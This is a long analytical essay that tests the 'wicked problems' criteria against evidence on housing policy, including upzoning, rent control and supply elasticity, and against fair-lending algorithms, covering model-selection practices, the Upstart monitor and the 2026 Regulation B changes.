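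A single average can hide this variety. In a 2023 study of more than a thousand American cities, Christina Stacy, Freemark and colleagues found that looser land-use rules increased the number of homes by an average of only 0.8 percent within three to nine years. Researchers associated with the American Enterprise Institute have criticised the study. *Reply to "A Critique of an Urban Studies Article"* (Stacy, Freemark and Lo, 2026) points out that many of the reforms were modest or hampered by procedure. The average is therefore a poor forecast for a reform on Auckland's scale, though an official planning one should not count on 5 percent.

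### New buildings, with and without subsidy

People who live near a proposed apartment block often fear that it will attract richer tenants and raise rents. Brian Asquith, Evan Mast and Davin Reed tested this in low-income areas of eleven American cities. They compared rents close to large new buildings with rents slightly farther away, and with rents near sites where developers built later. The new buildings lowered nearby rents by about 6 percent relative to these comparisons. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, summarise the wider literature more cautiously, reporting that some studies find that new construction slows the growth of nearby rents and others don't.

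New homes also affect people who never live near them. When a couple moves into a new flat, another household can take their old one and leave its own home vacant. Mast traced such chains from 52,000 residents of new buildings through six rounds of moves. In a simulation based on them, a new market-rate building for 100 people eventually leads 45 to 70 people to leave neighbourhoods with below-median incomes, most of them within three years, which frees their homes for others. A chain breaks when a newcomer from outside the region takes the vacant home, so new buildings should help poorer residents less in a city that attracts many newcomers.

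The effect of subsidised housing on nearby house prices depends on the neighbourhood. Rebecca Diamond and Tim McQuade found that prices close to new developments funded by the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit rose by about 6.5 percent in low-income areas, where crime also fell, but dropped by about 2.5 percent in richer areas with few minority residents. The same subsidy could therefore raise house prices when an official uses it to revive a poor district and lower them when an official uses it to open a rich district to poorer families.

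The tax credit may also add fewer homes than it pays for. Michael Eriksen and Stuart Rosenthal estimated that nearly all of the construction it funds replaces unsubsidised rental homes that developers would otherwise have built. If they are right, the credit mainly changes where homes are built and who can afford them.

### Rent control and cheaper mortgages

In 1994 San Francisco's voters extended rent control to small apartment buildings completed before 1980. Diamond, McQuade and Qian compared these buildings with newer ones that remained exempt. Tenants in the newly controlled buildings were 10 to 20 percent more likely to stay at the same address. But landlords cut the supply of rental housing in these buildings by 15 percent, mostly by converting them to condominiums or redeveloping them. The researchers estimated that this raised rents across the city by about 5 percent, so later tenants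 paid for much of the benefit to existing ones.

Gyourko makes the same prediction from theory. If rents do not cover a normal return, landlords will let buildings decline and invest elsewhere. He applies this to New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani campaigned on freezing rents in apartments where increases are already limited. Gyourko argues that the differences between kinds of rent control are not essential to his argument. The San Francisco study suggests that they do matter, because landlords there withdrew apartments mainly by legal means that a city can prohibit. In a city that forbids conversion, the loss of rental homes would probably be smaller and slower, though owners could still neglect repairs.

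Mortgage subsidies show that a policy can stop working even in the same country. After the Second World War, the federal government helped millions of veterans buy homes with little or no money down. House prices did not soar, because builders immediately put up more homes. On one Long Island site, Levitt and Sons built 17,000 homes, completing 35 a day in 1948.

The Trump administration's proposed 50-year mortgage would also help people borrow. On a $300,000 loan at 6 percent, it would lower the monthly payment by about $219 compared with a 30-year mortgage. Gyourko argues that where builders cannot add homes, buyers will bid up prices until the saving is gone. The same argument applies to the down-payment help that So and colleagues proposed. Helping a few thousand families would hardly affect prices, but in a city that builds little, part of the money from a very large programme would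 go to sellers.

### Do supply limits explain high prices?

The effects of all these policies depend on how readily builders respond to demand. Most housing economists also use that response to explain why some cities are so expensive. Gyourko compares growth in house prices with the number of permits for single-family houses in the following year. Dallas has issued about 50,000 such permits a year since 2020, close to its record, and in its median neighbourhood a house cost 3.54 times the typical income in 2024. Miami issued 20,000 to 25,000 permits in strong years in the 1980s and 1990s but has not reached 10,000 a year since 2006, and its price-to-income ratio is above 5. Detroit issues few permits and remains cheap because demand to live there has fallen. The permit data cover only single-family houses, so a shift to apartments would look like a fall in housing supply.

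Louie and colleagues challenged the standard view in 2025. They describe builders' response by an elasticity, *ψ*, which is the percentage growth in homes when prices rise by 1 percent. In their simplest model, if a city's total income grows by *Y* percent, then

growth in prices = *Y*/(1 + *ψ*), and growth in homes = *ψY*/(1 + *ψ*).

With income growth of 30 percent and a supply elasticity of 0.5, prices rise by 20 percent and the number of homes by 10 percent. With an elasticity of 2, prices rise by 10 percent and the number of homes by 20 percent. For the same income growth, cities with strict limits on building should therefore see prices rise more and the number of homes grow less.

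Louie and colleagues looked for this pattern in metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2020. They sorted the areas by four standard measures of constraints on building, including an index of land-use regulation and the share of a home's value that comes from its land. On every measure, income growth predicted the same rise in prices and in the number of homes in more and less constrained areas, with estimated elasticities all around one.

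The companion document *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives the example of San Francisco and Houston. Real house prices grew by about 2.4 percent a year in San Francisco and 1 percent in Houston, but income per person also grew much faster in San Francisco (2.2 percent a year against 0.83 percent). In both places, prices rose slightly faster than incomes.

Critics objected to the use of total income, which includes population growth. Econlib's *Never reason from a population change* argues that few people move to California because limits on building make it expensive, so its slow population growth does not indicate weak demand. The economist Salim Furth raised a related objection and suggested focusing on large, constrained cities. In *Response to Furth (2025)*, Louie and colleagues report the same result when they separate income per person from population. They argue that the result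 could be misleading only if building had become easier, in ways they did not measure, in precisely the constrained cities where incomes were growing, which they consider unlikely. The result also held when they used the shift to remote work as a source of new demand.

Murray and Helm observed that everyone seemed to interpret the paper by Louie and colleagues in line with their prior views, as one would expect from criterion 9. But the paper is compatible with more of the housing evidence than its title suggests. Louie and colleagues agree that if a city gains homes for some outside reason, prices should fall. They tested whether existing measures of constraint predict how cities respond to rising demand. The measures could fail to predict this because cities respond alike or because the measures are poor, and Louie and colleagues accept both possibilities. If the measures are poor, the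 result is little evidence of what a reform like Auckland's would do elsewhere. Their suggestion that looser rules may not affect affordability is therefore less well supported than their main finding.

In a follow-up more relevant to criterion 7, *Quality, Inequality and Understanding Housing Markets*, Louie, Mondragon and colleagues (2026) argue that no city has a single elasticity of supply. Suppose everyone in a city wins the lottery and nobody moves in or out. People will bid for better homes, which will raise prices but not the number of homes, as if builders could not respond at all. If many poor families arrive instead, builders may add cheap flats with little effect on prices, and supply in the same city will seem very responsive. In the data for 2000 to 2020, growth in income per person implied a low elasticity, and population growth implied a much higher one. An elasticity measured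 during a technology boom would therefore be a poor guide to the effects of immigration, even in the same city.

### What carries over from one city to another

| Policy | Usual effect | What changes its size |
|---|---|---|
| Upzoning | Owners build more where it pays | Sale prices, the value of existing buildings, the share of land upzoned, other rules |
| New market-rate homes | Older homes become available, and nearby rents often fall | How many newcomers the city attracts |
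| Rent control | Existing tenants stay longer, and landlords withdraw some homes | Whether landlords may convert or redevelop |
| Tax-credit housing | More subsidised homes | What developers would have built anyway; for nearby prices, the area's income |
| Cheaper mortgages | Buyers can bid more | Whether builders can add homes |

On this evidence, criterion 7 is too strong. The middle column describes general mechanisms, and officials would be foolish to ignore them just because their city is different. The right-hand column gives Rittel and Webber some support, because the size of an effect can vary from nothing to a doubling of construction. Even the direction of tax-credit housing's effect on nearby prices varies. Moving to Opportunity and HOPE VI also had different effects on teenagers.

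But a city can measure many of the conditions in that column before it upzones. It can compare sale prices with building costs and the value of existing homes on a sample of plots, as in the townhouse example, and estimate how many owners would gain by redeveloping. Doctors similarly adjust a dose to a patient's weight without treating every patient's illness as essentially unique. Planners are worse off than doctors mainly because they have so few cases to learn from. Only one city has upzoned on Auckland's scale, so nobody can separate the effect of the scale from the effects of Auckland's prices and its unified government.

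The ROAD to Housing Act, a federal bill, would suit this kind of evidence fairly well. The version that the Senate Banking Committee passed in 2025 would give larger grants to communities that allow more housing. It would reward additional homes and leave much of the choice of how to add them to people who know local conditions.

### The same test for lending models

Researchers have run a small version of this test on mortgage lending by applying one method to data from two different years. *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending* (Lee and Floridi, 2020) argues that lenders should compare the available models by what each would achieve and whom it would harm, rather than ask whether a model passes an absolute test of fairness.

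Lee and Floridi took 100,000 applications from the 2011 HMDA data, half approved and half denied, and trained five kinds of model to predict the lenders' decisions. They then imagined a single lender with $1 billion that lends to the applicants each model ranks as safest until the money runs out. Multiplying the $1 billion by the model's accuracy gives the "expected value" of its loans, so a model that is right 60 percent of the time scores $600 million. They used this value as a rough measure of access to credit and plotted it against the share of Black applicants the model would deny.

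Some choices on the chart were easy. A random forest was better on both measures than naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each fact about an applicant as independent evidence. The random forest's loans were worth $55 million more, and its denial rate for Black applicants was 10.7 percentage points lower. Other choices required a value judgement. A decision tree gained $15.6 million over logistic regression, but its denial rate for Black applicants was 3.8 percentage points higher. A lender using the chart must decide openly whether the gain justifies the additional denials.

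*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* repeated the exercise on 2021 data, using the same five kinds of model and nearly the same assumptions. Most of the researchers were from the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation.

| | 2011 data | 2021 data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Random forest ahead of naive Bayes | Random forest ahead of naive Bayes |
| Black applicants denied, with race left out | Far fewer with random forest than with naive Bayes | More with random forest than with naive Bayes |
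| Effect of adding race to the model | Slightly more Black applicants denied | Often fewer Black applicants denied |
| Best model | Depends on the lender's priorities | Depends on the lender's priorities |

A lender that switched from naive Bayes to a random forest because of the 2011 chart would have had good reason to reconsider by 2021. Naive Bayes with race included had the lowest denial rate for Black applicants in the 2021 data, but no American lender could adopt that model because ECOA forbids lenders to use race. The usual fairness measures did not make the choice any clearer. Of the five models in 2021, the random forest had the largest gap between Black and white applicants in false positive rates (43 percentage points) but the smallest in predictive parity (3 points).

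Two years of data are not enough to determine why the ranking changed. The mix of applicants may have changed, or lenders may have become stricter about different things. Both studies assume that every approved borrower repaid and every rejected applicant would have defaulted, so their models learn to imitate lenders. A change in lenders' habits would therefore look like a change in the models' fairness. Instability in naive Bayes could also account for part of the reversal. Its assumption of independence is false for mortgage data, and Lee and Floridi had warned that its results might be unstable for this reason.

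Both studies pool applications from across the market, so neither compares lenders. Differences between lenders could easily matter as much as the ten years did. In the 2011 data, the probability that an otherwise typical applicant was Black was 36 percent if the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured the loan and 19 percent if it did not. A model can therefore use loan type as a partial substitute for race. This substitute doesn't exist at a bank that makes no FHA loans, so a model that did badly on the national data might do well there.

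Lee and Floridi wrote that people who use their method elsewhere should adapt it to the local history of discrimination, the law and the priorities of that market. A second lender can reuse the procedure of choosing goals, measuring each model against them and debating the trade-offs, but it should not reuse the ranking.

As in housing, the mechanism carries over better than the size of the effect, but a lender can check whether a result transfers much more easily than a city can. It can retrain five models on its own applications within days, whereas Auckland had to rezone most of its land and wait about five years. This advantage applies only to choosing a model. A bank that copies another bank's programme of down-payment help will have to wait, as Auckland did, because it won't know whether the programme works for its own customers until they have bought homes and had time to fall behind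 on the payments.

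## Reports from fair-lending programmes and the law that governs them

Rittel and Webber's planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, and call the plan "good enough". If lending meets criterion 2 (no stopping rule), people trying to make a lending model fairer should also stop for reasons external to the problem. If it meets criterion 10 (no right to be wrong), someone should be held responsible for the model they settle on. Both predictions can be tested against interviews with people who do this work and a sharp change in American credit law in 2026.

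### How lenders decide that a model is fair enough

Examiners keep their reviews of lenders confidential, so outsiders long knew little about how lenders make this decision. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues approached more than 100 people involved in the decision and interviewed 35, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. None worked for a small lender or a state regulator, and the interviews covered credit in general rather than mortgages alone. Interviewees may also have described their employers' work favourably, so the shortcomings they admitted are probably more reliable than the successes they reported.

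Everyone who worked for a lender subject to fair lending law described a team responsible for compliance. The team usually begins by rating each model's risk, and it gives the closest scrutiny to models that decide who gets a loan. It then reviews the models' inputs. Some institutions keep a red list of banned inputs, a yellow list of inputs that need more analysis and a green list of those with a clear connection to credit.

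Models that approve or price loans usually get a disparate impact review. Reviewers may calculate the adverse impact ratio, or the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation. Mortgage lenders can use the race that applicants report. Most other lenders don't collect it and have to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

One lawyer's institution instead compared the model's predicted default rates with each group's past default rates, and rated the risk as low if the model did not widen the gap between groups. This test comes close to defining fairness as calibration. In the earlier example, a model that predicted default rates of 10 percent for group A and 20 percent for group B would pass, no matter how few people from group B the lender approved. A lender's definition of fairness can therefore determine whether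 its staff look for a fairer model.

Lenders that do look for alternative models mostly use a method called drop-one. An analyst removes one input, retrains the model, checks the gap between groups, then puts the input back and tries the next. For a model with 20 inputs, this produces 20 alternatives, although there are more than a million ways to combine 20 inputs. Several interviewees thought the method no longer works for complex models, probably because the remaining inputs can supply much of the information that the analyst removed.

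A few lenders search much more widely, training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one that performs within 1 or 2 percent of the best. An engineer at one such lender said the firm would spend a fixed sum on a fixed number of models, and that this met its need to show "that we could not have done any better". Training a fixed number of models can't show that, because the next one might have been fairer. But the cost of computing is probably not the main constraint, since Hays and colleagues found retraining very cheap, at least on small samples.

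A more important constraint is how much performance a lender is willing to give up. Many lenders measure performance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS), which is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the share of future defaulters the model flags and the share of future repayers it flags. If the difference is largest at a cut-off that flags 70 percent of defaulters and 20 percent of repayers, the KS is 0.50. An outside adviser described modellers whose model had a KS of 0.50 and who rejected alternatives with 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40. A tolerance of 2 percent would have made the 0.49 model acceptable. A former regulator knew of several companies that allowed no loss of performance.

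The adviser thought this was inconsistent, because the same companies would let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or even 5 percent before retraining it. This suggests that some lenders care more about why a model loses accuracy than about the loss itself.

The fair lending team seldom makes the final decision. Interviewees described it as an adviser whose recommendations an executive could refuse if the business accepted the legal risk. One lawyer saw no obligation to make unprofitable decisions. The same lawyer's bank often did not test models that used ordinary credit data, partly because staff were not sure what they would change.

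The ban on disparate treatment can also cut a search short. Many lenders withhold applicants' race from the people who build models, to keep it out of the models. Some builders cannot see the results of the fairness tests, and one engineer described being told to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Another institution gives its builders a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran it 150 times might work out applicants' race from the results.

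Examinations motivated all this work more than lawsuits did. Financial regulators can inspect a lender routinely, whereas the agency that enforces employment discrimination law mostly waits for complaints. A lawyer said the lender documented its searches mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. One engineer said firms had little interest in testing for groups other than those defined by race and sex, because regulators seemed content with what firms already did.

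This fits criterion 2 well. Lenders stop refining a model because of budgets, executives and examiners, none of which shows that the model is fair. Engineers stop refining a bridge for similar reasons, but they can first check it against a load standard that hardly anyone disputes. Some interviewees wanted the regulator to set a similar standard, a number for the acceptable loss of performance. This would spare them many arguments with colleagues, but it would refute the criterion only if applicants, lenders and civil rights groups also accepted that a lender who met the standard had done enough.

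### Upstart and its monitor

The case of Upstart, an online personal-loan platform, shows how hard it can be to agree on such a number. Its model used applicants' education as well as their credit records. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules under ECOA, sent the company a no-action letter, which gave it some assurance against enforcement over the model. In return, Upstart agreed to report on its decisions and access to credit for underserved groups. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, note that advocacy groups objected because the CFPB had not tried to replicate the company's fairness analysis.

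In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center reported that the lending platform Upstart would charge a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, more than an otherwise similar graduate of New York University. Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund then agreed that the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax would examine the platform's model as an independent monitor. The firm checked whether any inputs were proxies for race, compared approvals and prices across groups, and searched for alternative models. It found a gap in approval rates for Black applicants and proposed a way to choose a model that would narrow it.

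The monitor and Upstart disagreed about how much accuracy the company should give up. The monitor favoured treating an alternative model as equally good if its performance fell within the statistical uncertainty around the original model's. Upstart did not accept this, and they had not resolved the dispute by the monitor's final report in March 2024.

The KS example helps explain why statistics could not settle this. Suppose a lender tests its model on 1,000 borrowers who defaulted and 9,000 who repaid, and measures a KS of 0.50. The margin of error is about 0.03, so an alternative model with a KS of 0.49 is well within it. The lender could reply that both models were tested on the same borrowers, so the errors partly cancel and the small difference may be real.

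The alternative may also be expensive. If it catches 69 percent of the defaulters instead of 70, the lender makes ten more bad loans and, at the earlier example's loss of $80,000 each, loses another $800,000. More data would give a better estimate of the loss, but the two sides would still have to decide how much a lender should pay to approve more creditworthy Black applicants.

### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

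The law gives lenders a stopping rule of its own. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, a disparate impact claim has three steps:

1. The claimant identifies a specific policy and shows that it disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The lender argues that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that the lender refused to use a less discriminatory alternative.

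A lender that refuses mortgages below $100,000 need not defend the policy if it excludes Black and white applicants equally often. If it excludes Black applicants more often, the lender might defend it by showing that small loans lose money. The claimant could answer that a modest extra fee would cover the loss. If that is true, the lender should change the policy. Otherwise, it can keep the policy even though more Black applicants are excluded than white applicants, relative to the number who apply.

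A lender can therefore stop once it has a good business reason and nobody can produce a better alternative. This stopping rule is much less demanding than closing the racial gap in homeownership. As of 2022, nobody had successfully used the doctrine to challenge credit scores. Kumar and colleagues attribute this partly to federal agencies' broad view of what counts as a business need.

The rule is still vague where lenders most need it to be precise. Under the old commentary on Regulation B, an alternative had to meet the lender's need "as well" as the disputed practice did, and Upstart and its monitor were in effect arguing about what "as well" meant.

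### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

In April 2026 the CFPB removed this stopping rule and the duty behind it from Regulation B. The old text, from 1977, stated that Congress had intended an effects test for credit. Since 21 July 2026, the regulation has stated that ECOA does not include one. A lender still breaks the law if it treats applicants differently because of race, or deliberately uses a neutral-looking input as a stand-in for race.

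Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a law firm's guide for lenders, explains that the CFPB based the change on the wording of the statute. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and the law on age discrimination at work, which both contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise make unavailable". ECOA only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, which the CFPB takes to mean intentional discrimination.

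In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center takes the opposing view, arguing that Congress modelled ECOA on an employment case in which the Supreme Court had accepted claims based on effects. Congress also amended ECOA several times without rejecting the effects test. The wording does differ, but this history also matters, and courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Husch Blackwell notes that no federal appeals court has definitively ruled out such claims under ECOA, and that none has clearly upheld them in all contexts in a modern decision.

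Roughly 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal in about a month. By the CFPB's own account, most opposed it, but the agency adopted it substantially unchanged. The objections show that the parties had not accepted the new stopping point, though their number is poor evidence of what a 1974 statute means.

Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog for the financial industry, defends the new rule as clearer and more predictable. This is plausible, since a lender can more easily check whether its staff meant to discriminate than whether a fairer model exists. The blog also argues that lenders can now focus on "actual discriminatory outcomes rather than theoretical ones". This seems backwards, because the effects test measures actual outcomes.

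The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs. Until July, a bank could set up a programme for Black or female borrowers who probably would not have qualified for credit on its usual terms. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility. They may still use some other protected traits, such as age, but they must have evidence that each participant would otherwise have got no credit or worse terms. Nonprofit and government programmes mostly continue as before. In June the CFPB also withdrew its 2020 guidance on setting up such programmes, calling it "now outdated", according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

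This changes one of the illustrations of criterion 2. Gosciak and colleagues suggested that a lender with an accurate, unbiased model could go further by offering such a programme. A commercial bank with a programme that gave Black first-time buyers $10,000 towards a down payment would now have to close or redesign it. The bank could offer the money to everyone below a certain income. But if it chose neighbourhoods to favour Black buyers, the CFPB might treat that as intentional discrimination too.

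Opponents have filed two lawsuits against the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, arguing that the rule conflicts with ECOA and that the CFPB broke rulemaking procedures. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the other suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. They challenge the removal of the effects test, the limits on credit programmes and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying.

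### What still binds mortgage lenders

The change matters less for mortgages than for credit cards, car loans or Upstart's personal loans. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and most other loans secured by a home. In January 2026 HUD, which enforces that law, proposed to repeal its regulation on disparate impact. A repeal would remove the agency's instructions on how to prove a claim, but it would not overturn the Court's ruling.

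Several states have moved in the opposite direction. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025, and state officials have said that its provisions on automated decisions apply to lending. The MBA, the mortgage industry's trade group, sued to block the rule on 3 September 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) outlines the complaint. No judge had ruled on it when the article appeared the next day.

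According to the MBA, a claimant in New Jersey can compare a lender's results with census figures instead of its actual applicants. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of both Black and white applicants, but only 10 percent of its applicants are Black in a state where 15 percent of households are. Its adverse impact ratio is 1, yet Black households are underrepresented among its borrowers. This might be because the lender avoids Black neighbourhoods, or only because its branches are in a part of the state where few Black families live.

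The MBA also objects that the lender must prove that no less-discriminatory alternative exists, whereas federal law requires the claimant to produce one. The objection is serious because a lender can show that further retraining would be pointless but cannot rule out every possible policy. If a court took the requirement literally, no lender could be sure that it had finished searching for alternatives.

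The MBA mainly argues that lenders could protect themselves only by considering race, which federal law forbids. That argument is too strong for some remedies. A few engineers interviewed by Black and colleagues were comfortable using group results only to choose among already trained models. One said the firm's lawyers had approved this, although lawyers at other lenders were more cautious. The MBA's argument is stronger where closing a gap would require a lender to set separate thresholds by race.

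The California Fair Lending Examination Act requires the state to examine banks, credit unions and residential mortgage lenders at least once every four years, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The legislature gave the bill final approval in August by 60 votes to 11. McNamara (2026) reports in *California fair lending, condo bills force lenders to adjust* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it shortly before 6 October. If lenders respond mainly to examinations, the Act may affect their work more than another right to sue would.

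On 17 September, fourteen state attorneys general, including those of California, Massachusetts and New York, published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that they will keep enforcing bans on unjustified discriminatory effects. The guidance creates no new duties, but it warns lenders that the states have not followed the CFPB.

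| Law | Can a mortgage lender face a disparate impact claim? | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | No, according to the CFPB, though courts may disagree | New rule in force since 21 July 2026, with two lawsuits against it |
| Fair Housing Act | Yes, under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision | HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation |
| New Jersey law | Yes | The MBA sued in September 2026 to block the state's rule |
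| California law | Yes | The governor signed a law requiring regular examinations in autumn 2026 |

### A stopping point that moved while the models stayed the same

Suppose a company that makes personal loans approves 60 percent of Black applicants and 80 percent of white applicants. It knows of another model that would earn just as much and approve 64 percent of Black applicants, which would raise the adverse impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.80. On 20 July 2026, the company risked breaking Regulation B if it kept its current model. A change to the regulation allowed it to keep that model from 21 July, provided it did not intend to discriminate, even though the software, the applicants and their chances of repaying were the same.

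This is good evidence that the stopping point comes from outside the problem, as Rittel and Webber thought. But it doesn't prove that fair lending is wicked, because officials also change standards for fairly tame tasks. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. Measuring arsenic remained a tame task, and only the acceptable level was open to dispute.

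The lending case differs more clearly from the arsenic case in the reason for the change. The arsenic limit depended partly on evidence about cancer. The CFPB mainly argued that Congress had never authorised the effects test, and did not rest that argument on new evidence that lending models had become fairer or that the test had harmed borrowers. The law can determine when a lender may stop without determining whether its model is fair. A court could accept the CFPB's argument and still think that the personal loan company is treating Black applicants unfairly.

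The point at which lenders stop searching for fairer models may also have moved before the regulation changed. Black and colleagues note that the CFPB had already announced in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases based solely on statistics. Many lenders searched because of examinations, so a lender could have felt free to search less while the effects test was still in force.

Nobody has yet shown how many lenders have cut back their testing for discrimination. In interviews held before the new rule, several people thought that companies would not test unless somebody required it, and one adviser had seen little regular testing in insurance, where regulators had not insisted on it. But mortgage lenders still face claims under the Fair Housing Act and state law, and Husch Blackwell advises its clients to keep their monitoring in place. The largest cutbacks will probably be in unsecured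 lending, in states without strong laws of their own.

### Who answers for a wrong model or a failed housing programme

The dispute over the effects test also concerns criterion 10, which denies planners the scientist's right to be wrong. Liability for disparate treatment depends on what a lender intended. Disparate impact law also makes the lender responsible for consequences, unless the lender had a good reason and overlooked no better alternative. Rittel and Webber allow planners no such excuse. By removing the effects test, the CFPB has given lenders something closer to the scientist's right to be wrong, at least under Regulation B.

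Massachusetts still holds lenders to the stricter standard. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had not adequately tested its underwriting models for disparate impact. One model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A separate rule had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest also agreed to test its models and improve its oversight of them.

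Responsibility for the models fell on the company rather than on the people who designed them. This is usual in lending, and it can leave each person involved with little responsibility. The builders may not be allowed to see the test results, the fair lending team can only advise, and the executive who rejects a fairer model mostly risks the shareholders' money. According to Black and colleagues, fair lending law applies to lenders but not to companies that only sell credit scores. A bank may therefore have to answer for a score whose workings it cannot inspect.

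A lender can treat this kind of liability as a business expense. Suppose the fairer model costs $800,000, as in the KS example, and the only penalty for refusing it is a $2.5 million settlement. An executive who cares only about money will refuse unless the chance of paying exceeds 32 percent. Legal fees, bad publicity and a stricter examination next year all lower that threshold, while weak enforcement makes refusal safer. Some fair lending staff therefore appeal to their colleagues' consciences as well. One lawyer described asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what they were doing.

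Officials who run a failed housing programme face even less legal risk. Federal law generally bars damages claims over an agency's discretionary policy choices, and deciding which neighbourhood to clear or rebuild is usually such a choice. Voters can remove the politicians responsible, but many of the displaced families may live elsewhere by then. Urban renewal ended in 1974, long after most of the families in Atlanta and College Park had lost their homes.

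Housing officials can be sued for discrimination, sometimes under the same doctrine as lenders. *Inclusive Communities*, the decision that mortgage lenders now worry about, arose from a dispute over affordable housing. A Texas nonprofit complained that the state housing agency had awarded too many tax credits for projects in mostly Black parts of Dallas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court allowed claims based on discriminatory effects, but in 2016 the trial court ruled for the agency because the nonprofit had not identified a specific policy that caused the pattern.

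As a description of the law, criterion 10 is wrong about both fields. A lender can approve loans that leave families of every race worse off, and a city can build homes that few people want to live in, without breaking discrimination law. Lenders face somewhat more legal risk than public officials, who answer mainly to voters, because regulators can examine lenders before anyone complains and courts can award damages to the people they harm.

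Criterion 10 does better as a moral claim, but it has to allow for cases in which every choice hurts someone. A lender that picks an approval threshold, for example, has to accept some wrongful denials and some defaults. Rittel and Webber were right that a planner cannot escape responsibility by calling such a decision an experiment. But it would be unreasonable to blame a lender that weighed both harms carefully as much as one that never tested its model.

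## Surveys, public meetings and the advice given to practitioners

When a lender weighs wrongful denials against defaults, someone must still judge whether it weighed them well. Under criterion 3, solutions to wicked problems are good or bad rather than true or false, and many parties have an equal claim to judge them. Planners have long handled this by holding public meetings, and Gosciak and colleagues advise data scientists to do the same. Whether this is good advice depends on how much people's judgements of algorithms differ and on who attends the meetings.

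### How people judge algorithms that favour a group

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,193 US residents online. About half read about software that recommends job applicants for interviews, and the rest read about software that recommends which defendants a court should release on bail.

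The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the hiring software. A "fair" algorithm was equally likely to recommend people with similar records, whatever their group. An "affirmative" algorithm favoured members of historically marginalised groups over others with similar records, and a "discriminatory" one favoured members of historically privileged groups in the same way. A control group learned nothing about how the software treated different groups. The table shows how the other participants' ratings of the software differed from the control group's, on seven-point scales.

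| Hiring algorithm | Fairness | Trust | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | +0.67 | +0.44 | +0.59 |
| Affirmative | −0.55 | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Discriminatory | −1.44 | −1.24 | −1.43 |

Chance could explain both differences in trust for the fair and affirmative algorithms, as well as the lower support for the affirmative one. In the bail scenario, participants also preferred the fair algorithm, but they rated the affirmative and discriminatory ones about equally low.

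Liberals and conservatives rated the fair algorithm similarly. In the hiring scenario, they disagreed about the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms. The gap in perceived fairness between those two grew by about 0.4 points with each step towards the liberal end of a five-point political scale, and conservatives saw little difference between them. In the bail scenario, more liberal participants were again more critical of the discriminatory algorithm, but ratings of the affirmative one did not vary significantly with politics. Participants of colour rated the affirmative algorithm higher than white participants did.

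In a study by Lima and colleagues, participants rated the fair hiring algorithm an average of 1.2 points fairer than the affirmative one, and this gap did not change significantly with participants' politics. Liberals seem to have placed the affirmative algorithm between the fair one and the study's third algorithm. This is a weaker result than the paper's conclusion that liberals viewed affirmative algorithms as positively as fair ones.

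These results may not apply to lending. Lima and colleagues suggest that people accept group preferences more readily when candidates compete for a single job, whereas releasing one defendant does not keep another in jail. Mortgages are more like bail than hiring, since approving one applicant need not mean rejecting another. Earlier research on loans, cited by Lima and colleagues, found that people preferred decisions that considered each applicant's repayment rate.

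The survey also tested only one idea of fairness, equal treatment of similar people, and did not show participants its consequences. In the earlier worked example, creditworthy applicants in group B were more than twice as likely to be rejected as those in group A. Someone might approve of a lender that "treats everyone equally" and still object to that result.

### Whether disagreement means that no answer is correct

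Disagreement alone doesn't show that a question has no correct answer. People could reasonably disagree about whether a better neighbourhood would raise a young child's later earnings until the Moving to Opportunity experiment largely settled the question. Agreement doesn't show that an answer is correct, either. In the 1930s, officials across the country agreed to grade Black neighbourhoods as hazardous, even though the grades were unfair.

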